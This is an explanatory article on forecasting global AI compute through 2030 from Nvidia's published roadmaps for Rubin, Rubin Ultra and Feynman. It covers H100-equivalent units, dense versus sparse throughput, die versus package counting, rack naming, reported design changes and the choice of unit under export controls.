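# Using announced accelerator roadmaps to forecast available AI compute through 2030

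## What a roadmap-based compute forecast contains

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the massively parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. Chip makers announce accelerators years before shipping them, on public schedules called roadmaps, largely to help their customers plan. A company that wants to fill a building with accelerators in 2028 has to arrange money, land, power and cooling long before then. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, this need led Nvidia to publish the first of its current multi-year roadmaps in late 2023.

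A compute forecast estimates how much computing power the world, or one company, will have at a given date. A roadmap-based forecast takes the specifications of future chips from vendors' announcements. The calculation involves only multiplication and addition, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting the inputs right.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI models and hardware, supplies many of those inputs. The stated aim of its shipments database, *AI Chip Sales*, is to understand what compute means for AI progress and society, not to do financial analysis. Compute forecasts are also useful for regulation, because some rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027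 scenario, wants compute forecasts to help predict when future AI capabilities will arrive. Its timelines model includes a level of "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Market analysts at firms such as SemiAnalysis and banks such as HSBC estimate prices, volumes and delays for investors and the industry. These groups are not independent. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* draws on price estimates for one rack of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from both SemiAnalysis ($3.2–3.5 million) and HSBC ($2.6 million).

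### What the specification sheet counts

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a modern accelerator performs several petaflops per second (1 PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). The speed depends on the number format, which determines how many bits the chip uses for each number. The usual formats are BF16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits), which Nvidia implements as NVFP4. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

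Vendors publish a peak throughput for each number format, which is the rate the chip would reach if its arithmetic units never waited for data. Delivered throughput, the useful operations per second that a system sustains on real workloads, is always lower. Peak figures can also be either dense or sparse. A dense figure counts only operations the chip performs, while a sparse figure assumes that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros and includes the operations the chip skips because of them.

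A claim that one chip is "five times faster" than another is ambiguous unless it names the number format. Nvidia lists Rubin, the GPU it brought to market in 2026, at 4 PFLOP/s in BF16, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in NVFP4 for training, all dense. The headline figure of 50 PFLOP/s is for NVFP4 inference (running a finished model), and a footnote marks it as sparse. Halving the number of bits usually roughly doubles throughput, but going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples Rubin's.

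A forecast also depends on what it counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon. Lithography machines limit how large a die can be, so Nvidia joins two dies of roughly the maximum size in one package and sells the package as a Rubin GPU. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 of these packages and 36 CPUs, and its FP8 peak is 72 × 17.5 = 1,260 PFLOP/s. Rubin Ultra, the next product, doubles the dies in a package to four. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* describes a new rack, Kyber, that holds 144 of those packages, or 576 dies.

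Nvidia has not been consistent about whether "GPU" means a die or a package containing two dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported that chief executive Jensen Huang, presenting the roadmap in 2025, said the company had named Blackwell wrongly because each Blackwell GPU has two dies. Nvidia then called the coming Rubin rack "NVL144". By January 2026 it was calling the rack NVL72 again, and Lockwood, whose public notes track such hardware, points out that both names describe the same 72 packages. A forecaster who confuses dies with packages is wrong by a factor of two. For example, Huang counted dies when he reported six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, so Epoch AI records three million.

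### A common unit

To add up chips of different makes, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia GPU that dominated AI computing in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia's datasheet rates the H100 at 3.958 PFLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, and the dense value is half of that, as the University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* specifications make explicit. So one Rubin GPU comes to

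17.5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 8.8 H100e,

and a rack of 72 to about 640.

Epoch AI argues that the choice of format seldom changes such ratios, because throughput usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls. For Rubin, however, the same calculation in BF16 gives 4 ÷ 0.99, or about 4 H100e, which is less than half the 8-bit value. Other forecasters use different definitions. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to AI 2027, converts chips by multiplying operations per second by bit width. Two forecasts in "H100e" may therefore use different units, so it is worth checking their definitions before comparing them.

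The unit also ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running models. In November 2026, Jason Li estimated on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### The sum behind every forecast

Installed compute at a date is the sum, over all chip models, of the units delivered so far, times the throughput per unit, times the share still in service. In symbols:

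**C(t) = Σᵢ Nᵢ(t) × Pᵢ × sᵢ(t)**

Here *i* is the chip model, *N* is the cumulative number of units delivered by date *t*, *P* is the throughput per unit, and *s* is the fraction of units still working. A forecast uses estimates of *N*, *P*, and *s* for chips that do not exist yet.

One quarter of real data makes it concrete. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for the Nvidia and Google chips delivered in the first three months of 2023, just as H100 production was picking up. (The A800 and H800 were versions for the Chinese market.)

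| Chip | Units delivered | H100e per unit | H100e delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 63,933 | 1.00 | 63,933 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 88,023 | 0.32 | 27,753 |
| Google TPU v4 | 118,996 | 0.14 | 16,535 |
| Google TPU v5e | 39,100 | 0.20 | 7,764 |
| Google TPU v4i | 9,661 | 0.07 | 673 |
| Total | 319,713 | | 116,658 |

The newest Nvidia chips made up a fifth of the units but more than half of the compute. The number of chips alone is therefore a poor measure of compute, and a forecast depends heavily on when each new generation arrives.

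Vendors generally publish only P of the three factors. They rarely publish N, so Epoch AI infers it for Nvidia and AMD by dividing revenue by an estimated average price. In most of the resulting 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The database counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which can be well before anyone switches them on, so the compute developers can use lags behind the sum.

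The share of chips still in service gets the least attention, which is defensible for now. Epoch AI assumes a lifespan of three to six years but makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, because old chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up 1/2.5⁴ of it, or under 3%, so retiring all of them would barely change the total. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, the same chips would be about 20% of the stock. A forecast of a slowdown therefore needs a retirement assumption.

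### Compute per dollar and per watt

Dividing a chip's throughput by its price relates compute to budgets, and dividing it by its power draw relates compute to electricity. At the $25,000 price that Epoch AI uses, an H100 provides 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying this rate by the number of seconds the chip will run gives the total FLOP per dollar spent on the chip, which is roughly 10^19 for four years of continuous use at peak throughput. At its rated 700 watts, the H100 provides 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, which equals 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule because a watt is a joule per second.

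Buyers accept rising prices because newer accelerators do more work per dollar and per watt. The older A100 cost about $12,000, less than half as much as an H100, but did only about a third of the work, so enough A100s to match one H100 cost $38,000 and drew nearly 1,300 watts.

A forecaster can also use these ratios to estimate total compute from spending or power. If the number of chips in 2028 is unknown but AI companies have published their spending plans, compute is the chip budget times FLOP/s per dollar. If the electricity supply is the limit, compute is the available power times FLOP/s per watt. Power here has to mean facility power, which is everything the data centre draws, including cooling, networking and conversion losses. Epoch AI calculates chip-level power by multiplying the units of each chip by its thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. The data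 centre as a whole needs about twice as much. For Rubin, Nvidia gives a facility figure of 100 megawatts for 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Those 40,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 350,000 H100e by the 8-bit definition.

Compute estimates based on chip supply, spending and power all describe the same machines, so they should agree. When they differ, the smallest is usually the most credible because, for example, chips can't run without power.

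### Extrapolating a trend or adding up products

Total compute can be projected in two ways. The simpler is to measure how fast the total has been growing and assume that growth continues, without modeling individual chips: C(t) = C(t₀) × g^(t − t₀), where g is the annual growth factor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applied this method to the largest single machine. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. The other method is to list the announced chips, assign each a date, volume and throughput, and add up their compute.

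Extrapolating from past growth accounts for late products, slow factories, and chips from companies nobody was watching, because the past growth rate already reflects them. A build-up leaves out whatever the forecaster failed to list, and it relies on the vendor's dates. Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap scheduled the Kyber rack to arrive with Rubin Ultra in 2027. By July, SemiAnalysis was reporting that trouble with a large circuit board inside the rack had pushed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). A build-up made in the spring would have counted those racks a year early, although Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra chips in its existing rack design.

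The weakness of extrapolation is that the forecaster has to choose g. Epoch AI has estimated that Nvidia's installed compute has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its January 2026 estimate for all the major designers was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its latest figure, for the compute added each quarter, is 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These measure slightly different things, but each is a reasonable candidate for g. Over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, they multiply the stock by 28, 119 and 39 respectively, so the choice of data and starting year alone can change the forecast by a factor of four.

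A growth rate fitted to past data also leaves out the causes of growth, so it can't be used to predict when that rate will stop holding, or to test arguments that it will. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars take longer to complete, and because investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps.

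The roadmap is most useful for forecasting the next few quarters, when growth can be uneven. In October 2026, Epoch AI noticed hints that growth was slowing further. The change was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggested that it might be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no Rubin revenue up to July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion in the following quarter. Forecasters could not tell a pause from a slowdown using the growth curve alone, but they had good reason to expect the jump if they had read the roadmap, in which Nvidia promised Rubin in volume in the second half of 2026.

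Announced products can also help test whether a trend is plausible. Dividing the projected 2030 supercomputer's totals by its number of chips gives 10 PFLOP/s per chip at 16 bits, at $100,000 and 4.5 kilowatts each. Rubin's dense figure is 4 PFLOP/s, so the average chip would have to be two and a half times as fast as Rubin within four years. This gives forecasters a specific claim to investigate, instead of the general question of whether the trend will continue.

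A forecast for 2030, though, can't rely on the build-up alone, because no roadmap yet lists a product for that year. Nvidia's roadmap reached 2027 in June 2024 and 2028 in 2025. In 2026 it still reached only 2028, ending with a GPU called Feynman. The Next Platform expects a "Feynman Ultra" to follow, but Huang did not mention one. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2028 will be just 16% of the stock two years later. The other 84% would have to arrive in 2029 and 2030, with 60% arriving in 2030 alone. Some of it will be Feynman chips, since a generation sells for years after its launch.

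A forecaster can still choose how to extrapolate. The crudest option is to apply one growth rate to total compute. Dean split the growth into chip improvement, at 1.35-fold a year, and growth in the number of chips, at 1.65-fold a year, and tied the second rate to the capacity of the factories that package chips and make their memory. Multiplying the two rates still gives a trend, but forecasters can correct each rate using evidence about chip designs or factories.

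## Reading Nvidia's roadmap for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman

A roadmap slide usually gives a product's name, a year and one or two headline numbers. A forecast needs the same fields for every product: the promised date, the event that date refers to, the dies per package, the packages per rack, the memory and the throughput. If Nvidia hasn't published a value, the forecaster should leave the field empty or enter a labeled assumption, because people soon start treating a journalist's unlabeled guess as a specification.

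The record below is current as of late November 2026. It starts from Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap, as described by The Next Platform and Tom's Hardware, and labels later press reports "reported". HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is the stacked memory inside the package. Oberon is the rack Nvidia already sells, and Kyber is a planned rack.

| | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First named | June 2024 | June 2024 | March 2025 |
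| Promised date | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 2028 |
| What the date refers to | Volume shipments | Not stated | Not stated |
| Status | Shipping | Not yet shipping | Not yet shipping |
| Dies per package | 2 | 4 announced, 2 reported | Not published |
| Packages per rack | 72 (Oberon) | 72 (Oberon) or 144 (Kyber) | 144 (Kyber) |
| Memory per package | 288 GB of HBM4 | 1 TB of HBM4E announced, less reported | Custom HBM, capacity not published |
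| Headline FP4 peak per package | 50 PFLOP/s | 100 PFLOP/s announced, about half reported | Not published |
| Accompanying CPU | Vera | Vera | Rosa |

### What the date refers to

A year on Nvidia's roadmap can mean the year of announcement or the year of shipment. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Draws GPU System Roadmap Out To 2028*, which covers the March 2025 version, calls the dates "a bit slippery, and intentionally so". Its examples include the Grace CPU, which Nvidia announced in May 2022 and began shipping with the H100 in early 2023.

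The possible dates for Rubin span more than two years. Nvidia named the chip in June 2024 and in March 2025 promised it for the second half of 2026. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reported that Rubin systems were in full production but that shipments to eight cloud companies would not start until the autumn. The cloud company CoreWeave published test results that month, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) notes that they came from a pre-production sample. Rubin's first revenue came in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack "has shipped".

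The installed-compute sum counts delivered units, so the date to record is the start of volume shipments. News of "full production" came about a quarter before then. "Production" can also mean that customers are running the machines, rather than that factories are making them. Kerravala (2026) uses it this way in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, writing that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin "into production" in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

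Nvidia met its promised window for Rubin, but that window spanned six months. A forecast for Rubin Ultra should therefore allow for shipments starting at any point from July to December 2027. If Nvidia shipped at a steady rate from the first day, a July start would put six months of output into the 2027 total and a December start only one. The second-half date comes from Nvidia's 2025 roadmap, while Kerravala's account of the November 2026 earnings call gives only the year. Nvidia has never given a more precise date for Feynman than 2028.

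### The same name for different racks

Nvidia names its large systems "NVL" followed by the number of GPUs that its NVLink network joins into one unit. Because Nvidia changed its definition of a GPU, two of these names have each referred to two different machines. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) sets out the newer meanings. The table assumes the four-die Rubin Ultra that Nvidia announced.

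| Name | Roadmap | Product | Racks | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 2025 | Rubin | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| NVL72 | 2026 | Rubin | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| NVL576 | 2025 | Rubin Ultra | 1 | 144 | 576 |
| NVL144 | 2026 | Rubin Ultra | 1 | 144 | 576 |
| NVL576 | 2026 | Rubin Ultra | 8 | 576 | 2,304 |
| NVL1152 | 2026 | Feynman | 8 | 1,152 | Not published |

Suppose a 2025 article reports an order for 1,000 "Vera Rubin NVL144" racks. Each rack holds 72 Rubin packages, so at 8.8 H100e per package, based on Nvidia's current specifications, the order is worth about 634,000 H100e. A forecaster who assumed 144 packages per rack would get about 1.27 million, twice the correct figure.

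Mixing the slides in the other direction is worse. In 2025 Nvidia rated the NVL144 rack at 3.6 exaflops in FP4 (3,600 PFLOP/s). Someone who applies that number to the NVL144 of 2026 gets a quarter of the announced figure, because the newer rack has twice as many packages and each was to have twice as many dies. Power estimates can be off by the same factor. Huang said in 2025 that the Kyber rack, then called NVL576, would draw over 600 kilowatts. That is about 4.2 kilowatts for each of its 144 packages, but a reader who thinks it has 576 packages would calculate only about 1 kilowatt each.

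Dividing the compute per rack by the compute per package gives the number of packages, which catches most of these errors. For Rubin, the 2025 slide listed 3.6 exaflops per rack and 50 petaflops per package, and 3,600 ÷ 50 = 72. For Rubin Ultra, it listed 15 exaflops and 100 petaflops, which gives 150, close enough to 144 given the rounding. It's safest to store packages and dies in separate columns and keep the NVL name only as a label, with the year of the slide attached.

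An estimate of world compute doesn't need to count the eight-rack systems separately. Joining eight racks with optical links lets a model run across more chips, which can make the chips more useful, but it adds no FLOP/s. Patel and colleagues also expected Nvidia to build the newer NVL576 only in small numbers for testing.

Part numbers in the press are not a reliable substitute for the NVL names. The Next Platform called the Rubin GPU the R100 in 2025 and the R200 in 2026, and it only presumed that Rubin Ultra would be called the R300. Nvidia's own roadmap from late 2023 used placeholder names such as X100 for its 2025 products, which turned out to be Blackwell.

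### What moved between versions

The next table compares the three versions of the roadmap that include Rubin, together with press reports from the summer of 2026. A dash means the version gave no information.

| | June 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 | Reported since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year covered | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | – |
| Rubin's rack | – | NVL144 | NVL72 | – |
| Dies in Rubin Ultra | – | 4 | 4 | 2 |
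| Rubin Ultra's memory | "12S" | "16S" | 16 stacks | 8 stacks |
| Kyber rack | – | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Feynman's memory | – | "Next-generation" HBM | Custom HBM | – |
| Feynman's CPU | – | Vera | Rosa | – |

Nvidia has kept the same years for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman in every version of its roadmap, but it has changed the configurations a lot. These facts may be connected, because a vendor that can't build a design in time can simplify it to keep the date. If Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 with two dies per package instead of four, a forecaster who tracks only dates will count the prediction as correct, even though each package has half the promised compute.

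Rubin's throughput came out close to plan. In 2025 Nvidia promised 1.2 exaflops of FP8 per rack, and the finished rack has 1.26. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, far exceeded the 13 terabytes per second on the 2025 slide. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin at 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's 8 terabytes per second, or about 22. A forecast in H100e won't reflect this increase in bandwidth.

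Some of the apparent changes may come from ambiguous labels. The Next Platform read "12S" on the 2025 slide as memory stacks twelve chips high for Blackwell Ultra, but on the 2024 slide as twelve separate stacks for Rubin Ultra. So the step from "12S" to "16S" may not be the increase it seems to be. The total of 1 TB per package is safer to record.

Nvidia has also added and dropped whole products. In September 2025 it unveiled Rubin CPX, a processor for very long inputs, and expected to deliver it at the end of 2026. By March 2026 Nvidia had removed it from the roadmap. It had also added a different inference chip, the LP30, after paying $20 billion to license technology from the startup Groq and hire most of its staff. Forecasters could not have predicted the LP30 from earlier versions of the roadmap. Each LP30 performs 1.2 PFLOP/s in FP8, or 0.6 H100e, and a rack of 256 has about a quarter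 of the peak compute of a Rubin rack. Patel and colleagues point out that Samsung makes the chip and that it uses no HBM, so it doesn't compete with Rubin for scarce factory capacity. It therefore adds to Nvidia's total supply.

### How many dies Rubin Ultra has

Nvidia's published design for Rubin Ultra still has four dies. At the end of June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled that design in favour of a two-die one, citing "manufacturing execution concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) relayed the report, cautioned that it was unofficial, and estimated that the new part would be about half as powerful.

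The change has a plausible engineering reason. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, described a four-die package as 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, the maximum size of a single die. Packages that big are expensive and more often defective. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* also mentions warping and heat.

Nvidia's public statements don't settle whether the chip will have two dies or four. When Tom's Hardware asked in July about the reported Kyber delay, a representative answered, "Our roadmap is intact." James noted that this could refer to the original plan or to one that Nvidia had already revised. The November results announcement described the roadmap as "on track", which is ambiguous in the same way. Two dies seems the better working assumption, since several outlets have reported it and Nvidia hasn't corrected them.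 But the reports may all come from the same few suppliers, so it makes sense to keep the four-die version as an alternative case.

Nvidia's 2025 slide listed the Rubin Ultra rack at 5 exaflops in FP8, which is about 35 PFLOP/s for each of 144 packages, or 17.5 H100e. Half that compute is 8.8 H100e, the same as an ordinary Rubin. Nvidia would probably find some extra speed to justify the upgrade, as Tom's Hardware expects, but most of the increase in compute per package that the roadmap showed for 2027 would disappear.

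The effect on a rack is less clear. A Kyber rack with 144 two-die packages would have 288 dies and half the announced compute. But TweakTown described a "2+2" layout that puts two of the smaller packages on one board and keeps the original performance and memory. If Nvidia counts each board as one GPU, the rack might still contain 576 dies. Forecasters should check whether the finished product's specification describes a package or a board.

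World compute might not fall. Patel and colleagues write that a shortage of capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which makes the dies, is limiting accelerator production. If Nvidia gets the same number of dies and puts two in each package instead of four, it can make twice as many packages. A forecaster who halves the throughput per package but doesn't change the number of packages would then underestimate the total by half, an error that counting dies avoids. Memory scales the same way, since a package with four dies has sixteen stacks and one with two dies has eight, which is four per die in both cases.

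The amount of memory in each stack is also in doubt. In August 2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Levi Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory because of the HBM shortage. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight, which would cut each stack's capacity by a third if the chips stayed the same. The announced 1 TB is therefore an unreliable figure for calculating how many GPUs a large model needs. Eight stacks of the size originally announced would hold 512 GB, and eight shorter stacks would probably hold less.

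### What is missing for Feynman and after

Nvidia has not published Feynman's die count, memory capacity, bandwidth, or throughput in any number format. When Nvidia first named the chip, Mujtaba (2025) could report only one hardware detail in *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen Feynman GPU In Updated Roadmap*, "next-gen HBM". A year later Nvidia added die stacking, custom memory, optical links between racks and the Rosa CPU to its description of Feynman. It has since described Rosa's processor core as faster than Vera's but, according to BenchLife, did not give the number of cores or the cache size.

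Nvidia's public code on GitHub identifies Feynman as SM_140, Rubin as SM_107 and Blackwell as SM_100. Ibarra and colleagues take Feynman's number to mean a completely new architecture, for which programmers will have to rewrite much of their low-level code, as they did for Blackwell. Early Feynman systems could therefore deliver less of their peak performance, but the code doesn't give a peak figure to which forecasters could apply a discount.

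Press reports offer little help in filling the gap. In 2025 The Next Platform wrote that with Feynman everything "doubles up again", but the figures it gave were for networking equipment. In 2026 it reasoned that a Feynman package would have at least eight dies, because Nvidia will probably adopt a newer kind of lithography that halves the maximum die size from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Eight dies of that size would cover no more area than the four in the announced Rubin Ultra, so doubling the number of dies would not by itself double the compute. Stacking complicates the count further, because some of the stacked dies may hold only cache memory. Die counts, which help forecasters avoid errors with Rubin and Rubin Ultra, could therefore cause errors with Feynman.

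Uncertainty about Rubin Ultra also makes forecasts for Feynman more uncertain. If a forecaster assumes that a Feynman package will have twice the compute of a Rubin Ultra package, the estimate for Feynman is 35 H100e based on the announced Rubin Ultra and about 18 H100e based on the reported one.

Nvidia has named no products for 2029 or 2030. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and then interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that its supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. This suggests that Nvidia plans to keep making chips in large numbers, but not how fast those chips will be.

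A forecaster could extend Nvidia's usual pattern, which Tom's Hardware describes as a new architecture every couple of years and a product-line update every year. That schedule would bring an improved Feynman in 2029 and its successor in 2030. But past updates are a poor guide to the size of the next one. Blackwell Ultra raised dense FP4 throughput by 50% over Blackwell. Rubin Ultra was going to double Rubin's throughput, but if the reports are right, it will add very little per package.

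## Choosing which throughput figure to count

Each Rubin package adds from 4 to 25 H100-equivalents to a forecast, depending on the number format used to count throughput. This sixfold range would remain even if the forecaster knew exactly how many packages would ship. It is wider than the fourfold range from choosing among published growth rates and the twofold error from confusing dies with packages.

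The table gives dense peaks per package, in PFLOP/s. The last row, in terabytes per second, matters for inference.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.989 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| FP8 | 1.979 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| FP4 | No FP4 hardware | 9 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |

The Rubin column uses Nvidia's online specifications as of November 2026. For the B200, the standard Blackwell GPU, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 9 PFLOP/s of dense FP4, and the other two entries halve that figure each time the number of bits doubles. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Nvidia increased FP4 throughput in the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, by replacing many of the 64-bit units with FP4 and FP6 units. The table therefore keeps the B200's FP8 and BF16 rates for the B300. Blackwell chips in Nvidia's large racks have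 slightly higher ratings, which is why SiliconANGLE (2026) put Blackwell at up to 10 PFLOP/s in FP4.

Rubin is about 4 times as fast as the H100 in BF16 and 8.8 times as fast in FP8. The H100 can't do FP4 arithmetic, so an FP4 comparison has to use the H100's FP8 rate. By that comparison, Rubin is 18 times as fast using its FP4 training figure (35 petaFLOP/s) or 25 times as fast using its FP4 inference figure (50 petaFLOP/s).

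A compute forecast scales with whichever of these ratios it uses. Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. The same GPUs count as about 111,000 H100e in BF16, 243,000 in FP8, 486,000 in dense FP4, or 695,000 by the inference figure.

INT8 throughput is easy to confuse with FP8 throughput because both formats use 8 bits per number, and for years chips ran them at the same speed. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* (Mujtaba) includes a version of Nvidia's table that lists Rubin at only 0.25 quadrillion INT8 operations per second, an eighth of the H100's rate and a seventieth of Rubin's own FP8 rate. Nvidia has since removed the INT8 row from its page, but the figure still appears elsewhere, and a script that looks up "8-bit operations" in a chip database could easily pick it.

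### Why Rubin has two FP4 figures

Nvidia's inference figure of 50 PFLOP/s assumes 2:4 sparsity, in which the chip keeps at most two of every four numbers and treats the others as zero. It stores those it keeps, along with their positions, and multiplies only them, which halves the multiplications and doubles the rated speed. The H100's 16-bit rate, for example, rises from 989 TFLOP/s without sparsity (the dense figure) to 1,979 TFLOP/s with it. Patel and colleagues remark that "no one uses" the feature and treat the dense figure as the real one.

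In the same article, however, Patel and colleagues took Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s to be dense. The mistake was easy to make because Nvidia gave a separate, lower figure for training, and the earlier table that Mujtaba reproduced had no footnote on the inference row. By August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* was describing the number as "sparse PFLOPS". A forecaster who used 50 as a dense figure would have overstated Rubin's FP4 compute by 43%. Rubin Ultra's announced 100 PFLOP/s is probably sparse too, since it is exactly twice Rubin's 50. The dense value for the four-die design is therefore probably nearer 70.

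The headline comparison with Blackwell also mixes sparse and dense figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* relayed Nvidia's claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference performance. That ratio divides Rubin's sparse figure of 50 by Blackwell's dense figure of 10. Comparing the dense figures gives a ratio of 3.5. If sparsity doubles Blackwell's rating, as it does the H100's, comparing the sparse figures gives 2.5.

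Nvidia attributes the gap between 35 and 50 to a feature it calls adaptive compression. It explains how the feature works in attention, the part of a language model that weighs how relevant each earlier piece of text is to the current one. The chip first computes all the relevance scores in the ordinary dense way, then keeps two of every four. A step called softmax turns the remaining scores into weights, and the last step multiplies those weights by the stored contents of the text, skipping everything the compression removed. The chip compresses the scores while the model is running, so developers don't have to prune the model's parameters beforehand.

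At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said that the feature also applies to the other large matrix multiplications in a model, that most models need no retraining for it, and that operators turn it on with a flag. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports these claims and Nvidia's test results, in which sparse models scored about as well as dense ones. It also notes that the accompanying pair of generated images, which looked nearly identical, was one handpicked example.

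None of this explains why the gain is 1.43-fold rather than twofold. At least in attention, the first multiplication stays dense, so halving the time the second one takes speeds up the pair by only a third. A chip that ran 60% of its operations at double speed and the rest at normal speed would average 1.43 times its dense rate, which happens to match. But Nvidia hasn't published a calculation like this, so it is only a guess at where 50 comes from.

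For training, 35 is the right FP4 ceiling. For inference, 50 is defensible only if operators leave the flag on. The dense figure is the safer input until independent tests show that leaving it on doesn't hurt quality.

### Multiplying operations by bits

Forecasters can avoid choosing a number format by using total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). TPP is the same in every format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed.

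US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the number format. If the controls limited operations per second alone, a seller could get under the limit by quoting the figure for a slower format. When the Commerce Department adopted TPP in October 2023, it set the main threshold for AI chips at 4,800, counted in whichever format gives the highest TPP. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 also uses TPP, whereas Epoch AI counts dense 8-bit operations, on the grounds that 8-bit formats are now common for inference and for training at the major labs.

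Epoch AI argued that the choice of throughput figure seldom matters. This was true for the chips that made up most of the stock when Epoch picked its unit, but the argument is weaker now.

| Unit | Used by | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Dense 8-bit operations | Epoch AI's chip data | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Operations × bits, best format | Export rules, and in essence Dean | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
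| Dense FP4 against the H100's FP8 | Some vendor comparisons | 4.5 | 6.8 | 17.7 |

The first three units give exactly the same result for the B200. TPP and 8-bit counting differ on the B300 because Nvidia improved only its 4-bit speed, which gives 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, against 36,000 in the other formats. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4, so Dean's unit and Epoch AI's give the same result, and the 16-bit unit gives less than half as much.

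A forecaster therefore needs to know which chips two published estimates cover before combining them. They can safely add two totals made up of H100s and B200s. If one total contains many B300s, the two main definitions can differ by up to 50% for those chips. If the estimates include Rubin chips, any series in 16-bit operations needs to be converted chip by chip.

The choice also changes companies' estimated shares of world compute. Epoch AI counts Google's TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100e, the same as a B200. Switching to FP4 figures would double the B200's value but leave chips without FP4 hardware unchanged, so Nvidia's estimated share would rise even if shipments stayed the same.

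### Which format developers train in

For a forecast of training runs, the relevant throughput is the one for the number format that developers use. That format is hard to determine for the models that matter most, because the leading companies seldom publish it.

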